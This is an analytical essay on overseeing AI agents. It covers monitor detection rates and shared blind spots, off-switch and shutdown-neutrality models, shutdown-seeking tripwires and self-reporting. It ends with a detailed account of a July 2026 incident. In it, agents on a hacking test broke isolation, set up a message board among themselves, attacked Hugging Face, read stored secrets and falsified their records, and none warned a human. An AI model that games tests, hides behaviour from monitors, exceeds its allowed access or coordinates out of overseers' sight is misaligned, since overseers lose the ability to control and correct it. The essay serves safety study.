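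Even then, two things reduce the benefit. First, alarms tend to come partway through the job. If the harm builds up evenly over the 50 steps, the stops prevent about 63% of it, not 92%. Second, false alarms also accumulate. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, 39% of harmless runs will set off at least one. If every such alarm meant losing the full day's work, the company in example A would lose 0.39 per run, while even perfectly timed stops would save only 0.46.

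False alarms tend to bunch together, which helps a little. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a monitor checked each of an agent's tool calls at a nominal flag rate of 5%. If the flags had been independent, about 69% of episodes would have had at least one, but 59% did.

Reducing the loss from each false alarm helps far more. In OpenAI's monitoring of long-running agents, an alarm can pause the session, and the user can let the work continue after checking that nothing is wrong. If each pause takes ten minutes of an eight-hour day, the loss from false alarms in the 50-step example is only about 0.01 per run, provided that the user can tell a false alarm from a real one.

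### When one miss makes the next more likely

The 92% figure assumes that the checks are independent, meaning that a miss at one step doesn't make a miss at the next more likely. Suppose instead that half of all harmful agents have a 10% chance of being detected at each step, and the other half can't be detected at all. The average chance is still 5% per step, but over 50 steps the monitor catches more than 99% of the first group and none of the second, or about 50% overall. In the extreme case, where an agent that gets past one check gets past them all, 50 checks catch 5% of harmful agents, the same as one check would.

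Concealment creates this kind of dependence, because an agent that can hide its purpose at the first step can usually hide it at the fiftieth. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a company runs a coding assistant through 1,000 tests before using it 10,000 times. If a misaligned assistant (one with aims its developers don't want) inserted a security flaw in 1% of its programs whether or not it was being tested, its chance of passing every test would be less than 1 in 20,000. If it could tell tests from real use, it could behave perfectly in the tests and then insert any number of flaws in real use, and adding more tests would not expose it.

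Kovařík and colleagues also consider an assistant that can't tell tests from real use but can choose how often to misbehave. If it gains only from flaws inserted during real use, its best choice is to insert one in about 1 program in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing all the tests, and if it passes, it inserts about ten flaws in the 10,000 programs. Testing still helps, since it catches the assistant nearly two times in three and makes it misbehave less often, but the detection rate now depends partly on how often the assistant chooses to misbehave.

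Monitors can also miss the same things without any concealment. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) illustrates the appeal of layered protection with ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If their failures were independent, all ten would fail only once in ten billion times. Even a small shared weakness makes joint failure much more likely. Safety engineers call such a weakness a common cause, and *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) explains that it can account for most of the risk that two good barriers fail together. For example, two independent monitors that each miss 10% of harmful runs would both miss 1%. If there is also a 5% chance that a run falls into a blind spot they share, they both miss about 6%.

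AI monitors seem to share blind spots. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows from it or contradicts it. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when independent errors would be expected to produce less than one such case. By Kohli's measure, the panel supplied about as much information as two independent judges, and adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that number above 2.6. These figures may not apply to monitoring, because the task was different and people often disagree about such sentences. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that models tend to make the same mistakes, and more so when they are accurate or come from the same developer. A developer that uses its best model to watch its other models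 should therefore expect it to miss some of the same things they do.

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* suggests making protective channels depend on different physical quantities, technologies or power sources. The equivalent for an AI agent would be to combine monitors of different things, such as its actions, written reasoning and internal activations. Adding a different kind of monitor may be more useful than adding a second copy of a better monitor.

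### What the calculation leaves out

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the usual case for shutdown assumes that people can identify the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. The quantities q, d and s cover the first two conditions, but the calculation treats the third as satisfied because it counts a prompt stop as 0. If each stop also disrupts other people's work, stopping on alarms in example A, with 95% detection and timely alarms, is worthwhile only while the harm from the disruption is less than the value of about 42 days of the agent's work. Stopping an agent that runs an electricity network could easily do more harm than that.

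The calculation also treats its quantities as fixed and independent. People's attention fades over a long watch, so q may be lower at the end of a shift than at the start. *Beyond detection rate* analyses this decline with signal detection theory. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39% and 58% of the alarms from mainstream safety monitors were false, and warns that repeated false warnings make people less willing to respond, which can lower the chance that anyone acts on a real alarm. The agents that hide best may also be the most likely to resist a stop order. If so, an average obedience rate measured on well-behaved agents overstates s for those agents.

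Finally, the overseer's estimate of p may be wrong. Suppose a company believes it is in example A when it is really in example B, and its monitor detects half of all harmful runs. It expects to gain 0.74 per run but loses 1.52. The company would learn little from the number of alarms, which go off in 1.5% of runs instead of the expected 1.0%. It would learn much more by investigating them, because about a third would be real, when it expected one in twenty.

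## What an agent has reason to reveal or to hide

An agent can raise the detection rate by telling its overseer what it is doing, or lower it by hiding things. Its choice probably depends on what it stands to gain. Game theory gives some exact answers, starting with agents that want only to help.

### Why a helpful robot leaves its off switch alone

In the off-switch game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a robot that is considering an action worth U to a human, where U may be positive or negative. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but isn't certain what U is. It has three options:

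- It can act at once and bypass the switch, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can tell the human what it proposes and wait. The human then either allows the action, for U, or switches the robot off, for 0.

The human knows U and is rational, so they allow the action only if U is not negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0. Without waiting, the best the robot can get is max(E[U], 0). Waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

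Suppose the robot believes its action has a 90% chance of U = 10 and a 10% chance of U = −20. Acting at once is worth 9 − 2 = 7 on average. Waiting for the human to decide is worth 9, because the human blocks the action when U is negative. The extra 2 comes from the information in the human's choice, which reveals whether U is positive. A random failure, such as a lightning strike, would give the robot no information about U, so the robot would have good reason to guard against it.

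The benefit of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more certain of U, and it can become negative if the human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give its passenger an off switch. In the numerical example, if the human chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 9 − 11e. Once e exceeds 2/11, or about 18%, a robot whose goal is to help does better by ignoring the switch.

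### When the human cannot see what the assistant sees

The human in this game knows exactly what the proposed action is worth, but the overseer of an opaque agent does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the shared goal and the rational human but lets each player see only part of the situation.

Their main example is the File Deletion Game. A person wants to delete some files with the help of an AI assistant. The person's computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant has some code that is equally likely to be legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. If the code runs, both players receive the payoff in the table; otherwise, both receive 0.

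| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Suppose first that the assistant always waits for permission. The person sees only the version number. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so they refuse. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so they agree. The average payoff is 1.

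Suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only when the code is modern. Legacy code yields (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average. When the assistant asks, a person who knows its habits can infer that the code is modern, so they refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of 5/2. The overall average is 7/4, and Garber and colleagues report that no other pair of strategies does as well. The assistant therefore bypasses the person half the time, even though the two have exactly the same goals.

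An overseer who finds that an agent has bypassed its off switch therefore can't conclude that the agent has bad aims. The overseer could require the agent to always wait, which in this game lowers the average payoff by 3/4. That loss may be worth accepting for protection against an agent that doesn't share the overseer's goals. Garber and colleagues point out that the payoffs in such a model may leave out some of what people care about, so the strategy with the highest payoff may not be the one people want.

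If the assistant can talk and truthfully tells the person which type of code it has, the person can agree in only the two good cases, and the average payoff rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. The assistant then has no reason to bypass the person, because in this game its only motive for avoiding the switch comes from the person's ignorance.

### What better information does

Garber and colleagues prove that if the person knows everything the assistant knows about the situation, there is an optimal way to play in which the assistant always waits. They also prove that if the assistant knows everything the person knows, there is an optimal way to play in which it never waits. Both results hold even if neither the person nor the assistant knows the whole situation.

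Between the extremes, more informative observations never lower the joint payoff, provided that both players use them optimally. One set of observations is at least as informative as another if adding noise to what each player sees in the first could produce the second. The noise must be added separately for each player, though it may depend on a shared coin toss. The converse of this theorem also holds. If one set does at least as well as another in every game of this kind, it is at least as informative.

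A better-informed person does not always get more deference, as a variant of the File Deletion Game shows. The variant has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, they can't tell 1.0 from 1.1. Running the code on these two versions has an average payoff of (1 − 5 − 2 + 3)/4 = −3/4, so they refuse, but they agree on version 2.0. The assistant's best policy is to wait with both types of code, which gives an average payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

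If the person can see the full version number, the best policy is for them to refuse on 1.0 and agree on 1.1 and 2.0. With code B the assistant waits, because the person will block the one disastrous case. With code A the assistant does better to run the code without asking, for a total of 1 − 2 + 3 = 2 across the three versions. Asking would give only −2 + 3 = 1, since the person would refuse on 1.0, where code A works, and agree on 1.1, where it doesn't. The average payoff rises to (2 + 6)/6 = 4/3, but the assistant now defers only half the time. (Had it gone on waiting every time, the better-informed person would still have got 7/6, so they gain from the information either way.)

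Keeping information from the assistant can also make it defer less. In another example, an assistant fixes bugs for a programmer who may be a novice or an expert. When the assistant can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it defers unless there are many. When it can't tell "some" from "many", it defers only when there are few, and the average payoff drops from 11/6 to 5/3.

So far the person has made good use of what the assistant's behaviour reveals, but a real overseer may judge each request on its contents and never ask why the assistant chose to make it. Garber and colleagues show that more information can then do harm. In their example, an action is worth +1 in situation 1 and −4 in situation 3. In situation 2 it is worth either +2 or −3, depending on a second fact that has two possible values and is known only to the assistant. All six combinations of situation and fact are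 equally likely.

- If the person can tell only whether they are in situation 3, they agree in the other two, since the average there is (1 + 1 + 2 − 3)/4 = 1/4. The assistant asks when situation 2 would be worth +2 and turns itself off when it would be worth −3. The average payoff is 1/2.
- If the person can tell all three situations apart, they see that situation 2 averages −1/2, so they refuse there. The assistant can now do no better than to ask every time, and the average payoff drops to 1/3.

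In the second case the person ignores a good clue. An assistant that followed its earlier policy would ask in situation 2 only when the action was worth +2, so a person who understood this would agree in that situation and also get 1/2 with the extra information. But a helpful assistant that expected the person to ignore the clue, and could choose what to show them, would have reason to show them less.

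These examples prove that such things can happen, but Garber and colleagues leave open whether similar cases are common in practice. An overseer who gets better monitoring should therefore also learn when the agent asks for permission and when it doesn't.

### Shared goals, a single step and free feedback

Both versions of the game assume that asking has no downside and that the players meet only once. These assumptions matter more together. Suppose the robot in the first example learns from long experience that such actions are good 99% of the time. Acting at once is now worth 9.9 − 0.2 = 9.7, and waiting is worth 9.9, so the benefit of asking drops from 2 to 0.2. If each question takes up human time worth 0.5, a helpful robot that used to ask will stop. That may be the right choice, but its overseer now hears less about what it does, and would hear even less if conditions changed without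 the robot noticing.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the model to many steps and adds a penalty for asking. At each step the agent either acts or asks, while the human either trusts it or oversees it. The human can change the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human oversees in the same step. The paper's main theorem gives conditions under which any move towards autonomy that benefits the agent can't harm the human. The most important condition is that whenever either player gains by changing its own behaviour, a single quantity shared by both players rises by the same amount.

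In one of Overman and Bayati's simulations, an agent's usual route across a grid passed through lava. The agent learned to ask for help near the lava, the simulated human learned to oversee it there, and together they completed the task without any safety violations. The human knew nothing about the task and chose at random among moves that avoided immediate danger. An overseer may therefore not need to understand an agent very well if the agent asks for help at the right times. However, Overman and Bayati treat the shared incentives as something designers must build in, and they address failures that arise without an adversarial agent.

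Most of the reassurance depends on shared goals. In the File Deletion Game, an assistant that wanted to crash the computer could tell a person with version 1.0 that modern code was legacy code, and the person would agree to run it.

### Agents that do not mind when they stop

An agent with its own aims may try to make shutdown less likely. Thorstad describes a theorem by Thornley about an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone or act to make a press more or less likely. Under six assumptions about its preferences, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses the button will reliably act to prevent a press. The theorem does not depend on the method, so the agent could disable the button or keep the overseer from learning of a reason to press it.

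Thorstad questions the assumption that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button and not about the interference itself. He compares the agent to his dog, which would like to eat something disgusting it has found on a walk but drops it when he asks. An agent might similarly prefer to keep running but also prefer to stop if asked. This is a good reply to the worry about disobedience, but it does less to address opacity, because an agent that always stops when asked may still learn to hide the behavior that would lead someone to ask.

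Thornley proposes training agents to be neutral about when they shut down. In training, the agent chooses between options that end in shutdown at different times, and it earns less reward if it keeps choosing the same run length. It learns to choose between different lengths at random, while still having preferences between outcomes that end at the same time. Thornley argues that a competent agent trained this way will not accept any loss just to change the probability of shutdown at one time or another. He and his co-authors have tested the method successfully, but only on simple agents.

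His example of an agent that values only paperclips can be adapted to hiding. Suppose the agent could have made one more paperclip with the effort it spends on hiding, but hiding greatly reduces the chance that the overseer stops it early.

| | Paperclips if stopped early | Paperclips if stopped late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works openly | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Hides | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

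An ordinary paperclip maximiser hides, because it expects to make 1.8 paperclips by hiding and 1.2 by working openly. A neutral agent compares the two options separately for each stopping time. It would make one paperclip fewer by hiding whether it stops early or late, so it works openly. Neutrality therefore removes one reason to hide.

An agent that is neutral about when it is shut down has no reason to hide information just to delay shutdown, but only if hiding has some drawback for the agent. A model that solves a problem without writing out its steps may save effort, and neutrality gives it no reason to write more. Neutrality also doesn't remove the reason to hide information when hiding helps the agent in some way besides delaying shutdown.

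Thornley accepts that neutral agents may also be reckless. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 honestly, after which it will almost certainly go on to earn another $100, or steal $2, after which it will almost certainly be shut down before it can earn the $100. A neutral agent steals, because stealing leaves it $1 better off than honesty whether shutdown comes early or late. It ignores the fact that stealing makes early shutdown far more likely, so the threat of shutdown does not deter it.

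This could still benefit the overseer overall, because open misbehaviour is easier to catch. In example A from the earlier calculation, one run in a thousand does harm equal to 500 days' work. With a monitor that catches half of the harmful runs in time, the agent and its switch are together worth 0.74 per run. If neutrality raised detection to 95%, the company would be better off unless harmful runs became nearly ten times as common. This assumes that every stop comes before any damage. Thorstad also warns that technical solutions to the shutdown problem tend to make models perform considerably worse, and the calculation doesn't include that loss.

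### Reasons to hide that have nothing to do with shutdown

An overseer who finds a problem may retrain the agent, mark down its work, or cancel orders it has placed and let it carry on, instead of shutting it down. An agent can be neutral about shutdown and still have reason to avoid all of these other responses.

Retraining is the most troublesome case. Suppose that the paperclip agent also cares about paperclips made after it has stopped, and that its developers would retrain the model if they found out about its obsession. Then, whenever the agent stops, more paperclips will follow if nobody finds out. A neutral agent with these preferences would give something up to keep its obsession hidden. Thornley argues that if a neutral agent behaves in unwanted ways, developers can stop it, correct its preferences and try again as often as they need to. This is an advantage over an agent that resists,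 but developers can correct only the preferences they know about.

Hiding to win reward requires even less of an agent. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, describe an attempt to train a simulated robot to pick up a ball. The robot learned to hover its hand in front of the ball, which fooled the people scoring it into thinking it had grasped the ball. Nobody had threatened to switch it off, and it need not have known that it was deceiving anyone. It received a better score when it looked successful. Garber and colleagues cite research by Lang and others showing that when people rate a model's work without seeing all of it, training may likewise favour work that looks good but has hidden flaws.

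Neutrality may help with an agent that hides information to avoid being stopped, but it does nothing about an agent that hides information for reward. That problem calls for people who can check the work properly before they score it. An overseer who finds that an agent has concealed something would need to know why before choosing a remedy, and the reason is hard to learn from an opaque agent.

### Agents that want to be switched off

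Goldstein and Robinson go further than neutrality and propose agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. The developers put obstacles in the way of shutdown and remove them once the agent has done some useful work. For a weak agent, working is the easiest way to reach that goal. An agent strong enough to get around the obstacles shuts itself down, so nobody has to notice that it has become dangerous.

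Developers can match the obstacles to particular abilities. If they are worried about hacking, they can keep the shutdown button in a safe that opens only when someone cracks a cryptographic code. If they are worried about internet access, they can put the shutdown instructions on a website. Goldstein and Robinson call this a tripwire. It addresses opacity because developers learn about a hidden ability from what the agent does with it, without reading the agent's reasoning or internals.

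In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer develops the idea with two sandboxes (sealed environments for running software), one inside the other, and a simple off button between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, while the inner one is weaker, so that any worrying ability provides a quick way out of it. To detect skill at manipulating people, for example, the developers might set puzzles about what people think and feel, and make solving them easier than manipulating anyone. This tripwire is meant for an AI that wants to set it off, whereas Conitzer notes that ordinary tripwires have trouble with an AI that wants to avoid detection.

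A long-standing objection is that an agent that wants to be shut down might provoke people into stopping it, for example by producing disturbing pictures when asked for cute pictures of animals. Goldstein and Robinson reply that developers would notice and could then change the setup so that misbehaviour became a poor route to shutdown. For instance, developers might leave the agent running with too little computing power to do anything more to bring about its shutdown. Visible provocation seems a much smaller problem than hidden harm. But an agent that gains by alarming people also has reason to report dangers that don't exist, so an overseer could learn little from its warnings.

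Training might also instil a slightly different goal, such as pressing the button for its own sake, and the agent might then disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that earns reward for steps towards shutdown and stays on indefinitely to collect more. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that their proposal doesn't help with an agent that pretends to be safe during tests, or with one whose goals change later. They also accept that a shutdown-seeking agent may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, which would give it something to hide.

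Conitzer sets out what would have to be true for the scheme to guarantee safety. For every dangerous level of ability, there must be some lower level such that:

1. An agent at the lower level can get out of the inner sandbox.
2. Developers test an agent between the two levels, and finish the test before they try anything stronger.
3. That agent gets out and presses the button immediately.
4. The developers then stop building stronger agents.

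If all four conditions hold, nobody ever builds an agent at the dangerous level. Conitzer considers these assumptions strong and especially doubts that people would keep to the fourth. They might respond to a shutdown by making the inner sandbox harder to escape and switching the agent back on. Opacity is a problem for the third condition, since developers would need to know that the agent has the goal they tried to give it. Conitzer also worries that an agent might delay its shutdown, perhaps to make conditions more favourable for it or to help similar AI systems shut down too.

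An untripped tripwire is therefore some evidence of safety but not proof. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that an agent has a dangerous ability and an 80% chance that training gave it the shutdown goal. If the two are independent, and an agent with both would always trip the wire, then an untripped wire should lower the developers' estimate of danger from 10% to about 2%. That is a large reduction for a test that requires no insight into the agent. The reduction would be smaller if agents with dangerous abilities were also the most likely to have some other goal.

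### Agents that report their own faults

An agent that told its overseer about every problem would make outside detection much less important. Corrigibility already includes part of this, because a corrigible agent is honest and reports broken safety measures. A general duty to report would also cover harm the agent has done or expects to do.

Such a duty would help most where the agent already knows what the overseer needs to know. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target in Anthropic's test was a real company. If it had told the staff then, they could have ended the run months before anyone read the transcript. OpenAI's agents also warned nobody in July 2026.

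When an assistant and its overseer share goals, there is a mathematical case for reporting. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, there is an optimal way to play in which it always defers. They also show that when communication is limited, letting the assistant send a few more messages can make it defer less. In the File Deletion Game, one word was enough to convey everything the assistant had observed. But an agent that has read thousands of files can't report everything it saw in a form anyone would have time to read, so it has to choose what matters, and its overseer depends on that choice.

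Neutrality about shutdown can conflict with a duty to report. In Thornley's version of the shutdown problem, the agent should not try to prevent or cause a press of the button, but an honest report of serious harm may well cause one. Thorstad drops the requirement not to cause a press, because an agent heading for catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage its own shutdown. Neutrality removes a reason for the agent to keep quiet but doesn't give it a reason to speak. Developers can reconcile neutrality with reporting by training a neutral agent to value honesty in its own right.

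Reports from an agent that may be dishonest can be worse than no reports. In the File Deletion Game, a person who believes whatever the assistant tells them about the code gets an average payoff of 2 if the assistant is always truthful. If it always lies, they run legacy code on version 2.0 and modern code on version 1.0, and get (−1 − 5)/4 = −3/2. Ignoring the reports yields 1 in either case. Believing the reports is therefore better than ignoring them only if more than five in seven, or about 71%, are true. The person can't learn from the reports alone what share of them are true.

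Relying on agents' reports of harm can also lead developers to overestimate their progress. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful runs a year, half by agents that report 90% of their harmful runs and half by agents that report none. The developers then learn of 450 runs, or 45%. They study these and eliminate four-fifths of the harmful runs by the agents that report. The next year they receive only 90 reports, a fall of 80%, but there are still 600 harmful runs, a fall of only 40%. The developers also now learn of just 15% of harmful runs, down from 45%.

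An overseer can check an agent's reports by planting known faults and counting how many the agent mentions. If the agent reports all of 20 independent planted faults, the overseer can be 95% confident that it would report at least 86% of faults like them. But an agent that can recognise planted faults could report those and conceal the real ones. It is harder for an agent to fool a check that compares its reports with independent records of what it did. However, if developers penalise the false reports they catch, training may favour falsehoods that the check would miss, so developers would be wise to keep some checks out of training.

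## Why OpenAI's agents were not stopped sooner in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on OpenAI's machines, and OpenAI could have switched them off at any time. It began shutting them down on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended and about seven weeks after some of its staff first saw agents getting onto the internet without permission.

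The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a program with a particular flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden string of characters known as the flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. It had turned off some of its usual safeguards so the test would show the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

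Two accounts came out on 26 August, one from OpenAI and one from independent researchers. OpenAI published a technical report, which it summarized in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three researchers learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

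### Warnings before the break-in

The trouble began during training on 12 May, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking whether any other agent had it. The note was on a shared server that OpenAI provided for installing software. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May agents were also using the server to reach the internet. OpenAI says that an internal team noticed some of this around the time it happened, but the leaders who handled the next stage in July did not know about the message board.

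On 27 June a security tool raised an alert because something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

OpenAI doesn't explain this advice. Perhaps an alert about hacking seemed normal during a hacking test. But the agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, and the responders knew they weren't. In the earlier example, where a harmful run does damage equal to 500 times the value of a day's work, an overseer should stop an agent with even a 0.2% chance of doing harm. The advice makes sense only if the staff thought any damage would stay inside the test environment, or that stopping the run would be very disruptive.

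The agents went on for another week and produced so much traffic that the server failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders investigating the failure discovered that agents had taken control of the server and created an account on it. The responders took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it with the known holes closed. The rebuild erased the message board as a side effect. OpenAI paused some tests during this work and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

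At six minutes past midnight on 8 July (UTC), agents reached the internet again. They had a new message board by that afternoon.

The repairs had fixed faults in the server, but the agents still had their reasons for attacking it. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those are probably impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for other ways to pass, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the new board were among those 198. OpenAI also says that the research model had trained during the weeks when the first message board existed. Anything the model had learned from using that board remained after the board was erased.

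### The break-in and the response

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Agents first took confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 the next morning, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands there. They eventually ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of source code.

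OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 of them communicated on the main board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that were active on the board at the time and had been there for at least four hours, over 90% took part.

Most of the agents then dropped out of the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of them stopped running at once, and all eleven that the investigation classed as the most important coordinators were gone by early that day. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them but don't know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

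Hugging Face had detected the intrusion without seeing any of the agents' reasoning. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses language models to sort through security signals, and a pattern across several signals exposed the attack. It then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. But when it made the intrusion public on 16 July, it didn't know which model was behind the attack. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

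OpenAI's own alert, at 12:03 on 19 July, concerned a different target. The agents had turned back to OpenAI's infrastructure, and a security tool detected unusual activity linked to the software server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool itself.

On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had saved, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same incident. That day, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. On 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family, but it then found one more version still running and shut that down on 29 July. OpenAI does not describe any agent resisting shutdown.

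### What was missing at each stage

| Date | What OpenAI's staff had seen | What they did | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents using a message board and the internet | The warning did not reach the leaders who needed it | Escalation |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the network and sharing messages | Let the run continue | An understanding of what the alarm meant |
| 5–7 July | Agents in control of a server | Repaired the server and restarted the tests | An understanding of why the agents had attacked it |
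| 8–18 July | No alert about the agents | Let the tests continue | An alarm |
| 19–20 July | Unusual activity linked to the server | Stopped the tests | A faster response |

From 8 to 18 July, nobody had a reason to use the off switch. OpenAI already had AI monitors that read the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but it says the monitors did not run on these tests.

Staff had an alarm on 27 June. The earlier calculation overstates the switch's value here because it assumes that the overseer stops the agent at every alarm. If an alarm, real or false, leads to a stop with probability r, the expected gain from stopping falls from G to rG. In example A, a monitor with 95% detection and timely alarms makes the switch worth 0.465. If staff dismiss half the alarms, the switch is worth 0.23, slightly less than with a monitor that catches half of all harmful runs and staff who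 act on every alarm.

The shutdown of 5 July only delayed the agents until the tests resumed, even though staff took the alarm seriously and acted within a day. An overseer who doesn't know why an agent misbehaved can't tell when it is safe to switch it back on. The responders found and fixed real faults in the server, which may even have made them more confident that a restart was safe.

### Twelve hundred agents and no warning

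Any of the agents could have made up for the missing alarm by telling a person. Wijk and colleagues searched the agents' transcripts for any that tried to warn a human or considered doing so. They found between three and six that considered it and none that tried. Some decided that reporting wasn't part of their task. Others saw no way to reach a person and didn't look for a way. A few posted their concerns on the message board instead and treated the other agents as the authority.

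This was not because the agents thought they were doing what OpenAI wanted. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some refused to take part. Two agents were using a computer that agents had hacked when one asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. The other vetoed the email as social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and the first agent complied.

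If each of the 1,200 agents had had an independent 1% chance of warning someone, at least one warning would have been almost certain. The chance was therefore probably far below 1%, or the agents' choices were strongly linked. A strong link is plausible, since nearly all the agents ran on one model and could see that the others were carrying on. A thousand such agents may be little more likely to produce a warning than one.

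### How much the investigation can establish

Wijk and colleagues studied what the agents did. Their agreement with OpenAI covered 26 June to 13 July, and did not cover the events of May, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or the company's handling of the incident. Nearly all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. Everything known about why staff let the June run continue, or who knew about the message board on 5 July, therefore comes from OpenAI.

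OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment, but they acknowledge that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents.

For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which covered only around 30% of the relevant activity. They did not discover that agents had falsified parts of their own records until the third visit, when they had about 1,300 transcripts covering more than 90% of the activity.

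The most awkward limitation is the investigators' reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the material. The model made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues can't rule out that the model lied to them. Cotra said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that the team doesn't believe it did, but can't confirm this.

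The finding that no agent warned a human comes from one of these AI searches. A similar search for falsified records missed some cases the investigators found by other means, so more agents may have considered a warning than the search found. The search is less likely to have missed a warning that reached someone, because that person would have known about it.

### Unread or unreadable

Another explanation is that OpenAI had poor security and didn't pay attention, and that opacity had little to do with the incident. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), an OpenAI employee says the company carefully monitors agents on its coding platform but runs tests on a separate system that it doesn't monitor by default. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former contractor for OpenAI, pointed out to Booth that a test environment connected to a service for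 downloading software was never truly sealed. She contrasted it with nuclear plants, which often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet.

Much evidence supports this reading. The agents' written reasoning was often very clear. One agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were attacking too. OpenAI found the models "highly explicit" about their attempts to deceive the program that scored them. The models seldom showed any interest in hiding from people. A search for agents that planned to disguise their written reasoning found none.

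But nobody could have read all the transcripts. They often run to many millions of tokens, the pieces of words that models process. Even if each of the 1,300 had only a million tokens, one person reading full time at an ordinary speed would need about thirty years. These transcripts came only from agents that used the board, and OpenAI would have had to find them among tens of thousands. In practice, a company can keep up with this much text only by having AI read it, which depends more on money and planning than on staff attention.

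Wijk and colleagues didn't always understand the text they read. They at first took "PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the board, for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name. Even with complete transcripts, they marked some passages of reasoning where they weren't sure of the meaning.

The agents' motive was also easy to get wrong. In its first statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said all the evidence suggested the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the board, but held back because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. Among 100 agents that joined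 the attack in its busiest hour for recruitment, about 60% mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. GPT-5.6 Sol assigned these labels, and the investigators didn't check them closely.

Knowing an agent's motive matters for stopping it because it helps people predict what the agent will do next. Someone who thought the agents were only trying to get answers would have expected them to become less active once they had the flags.

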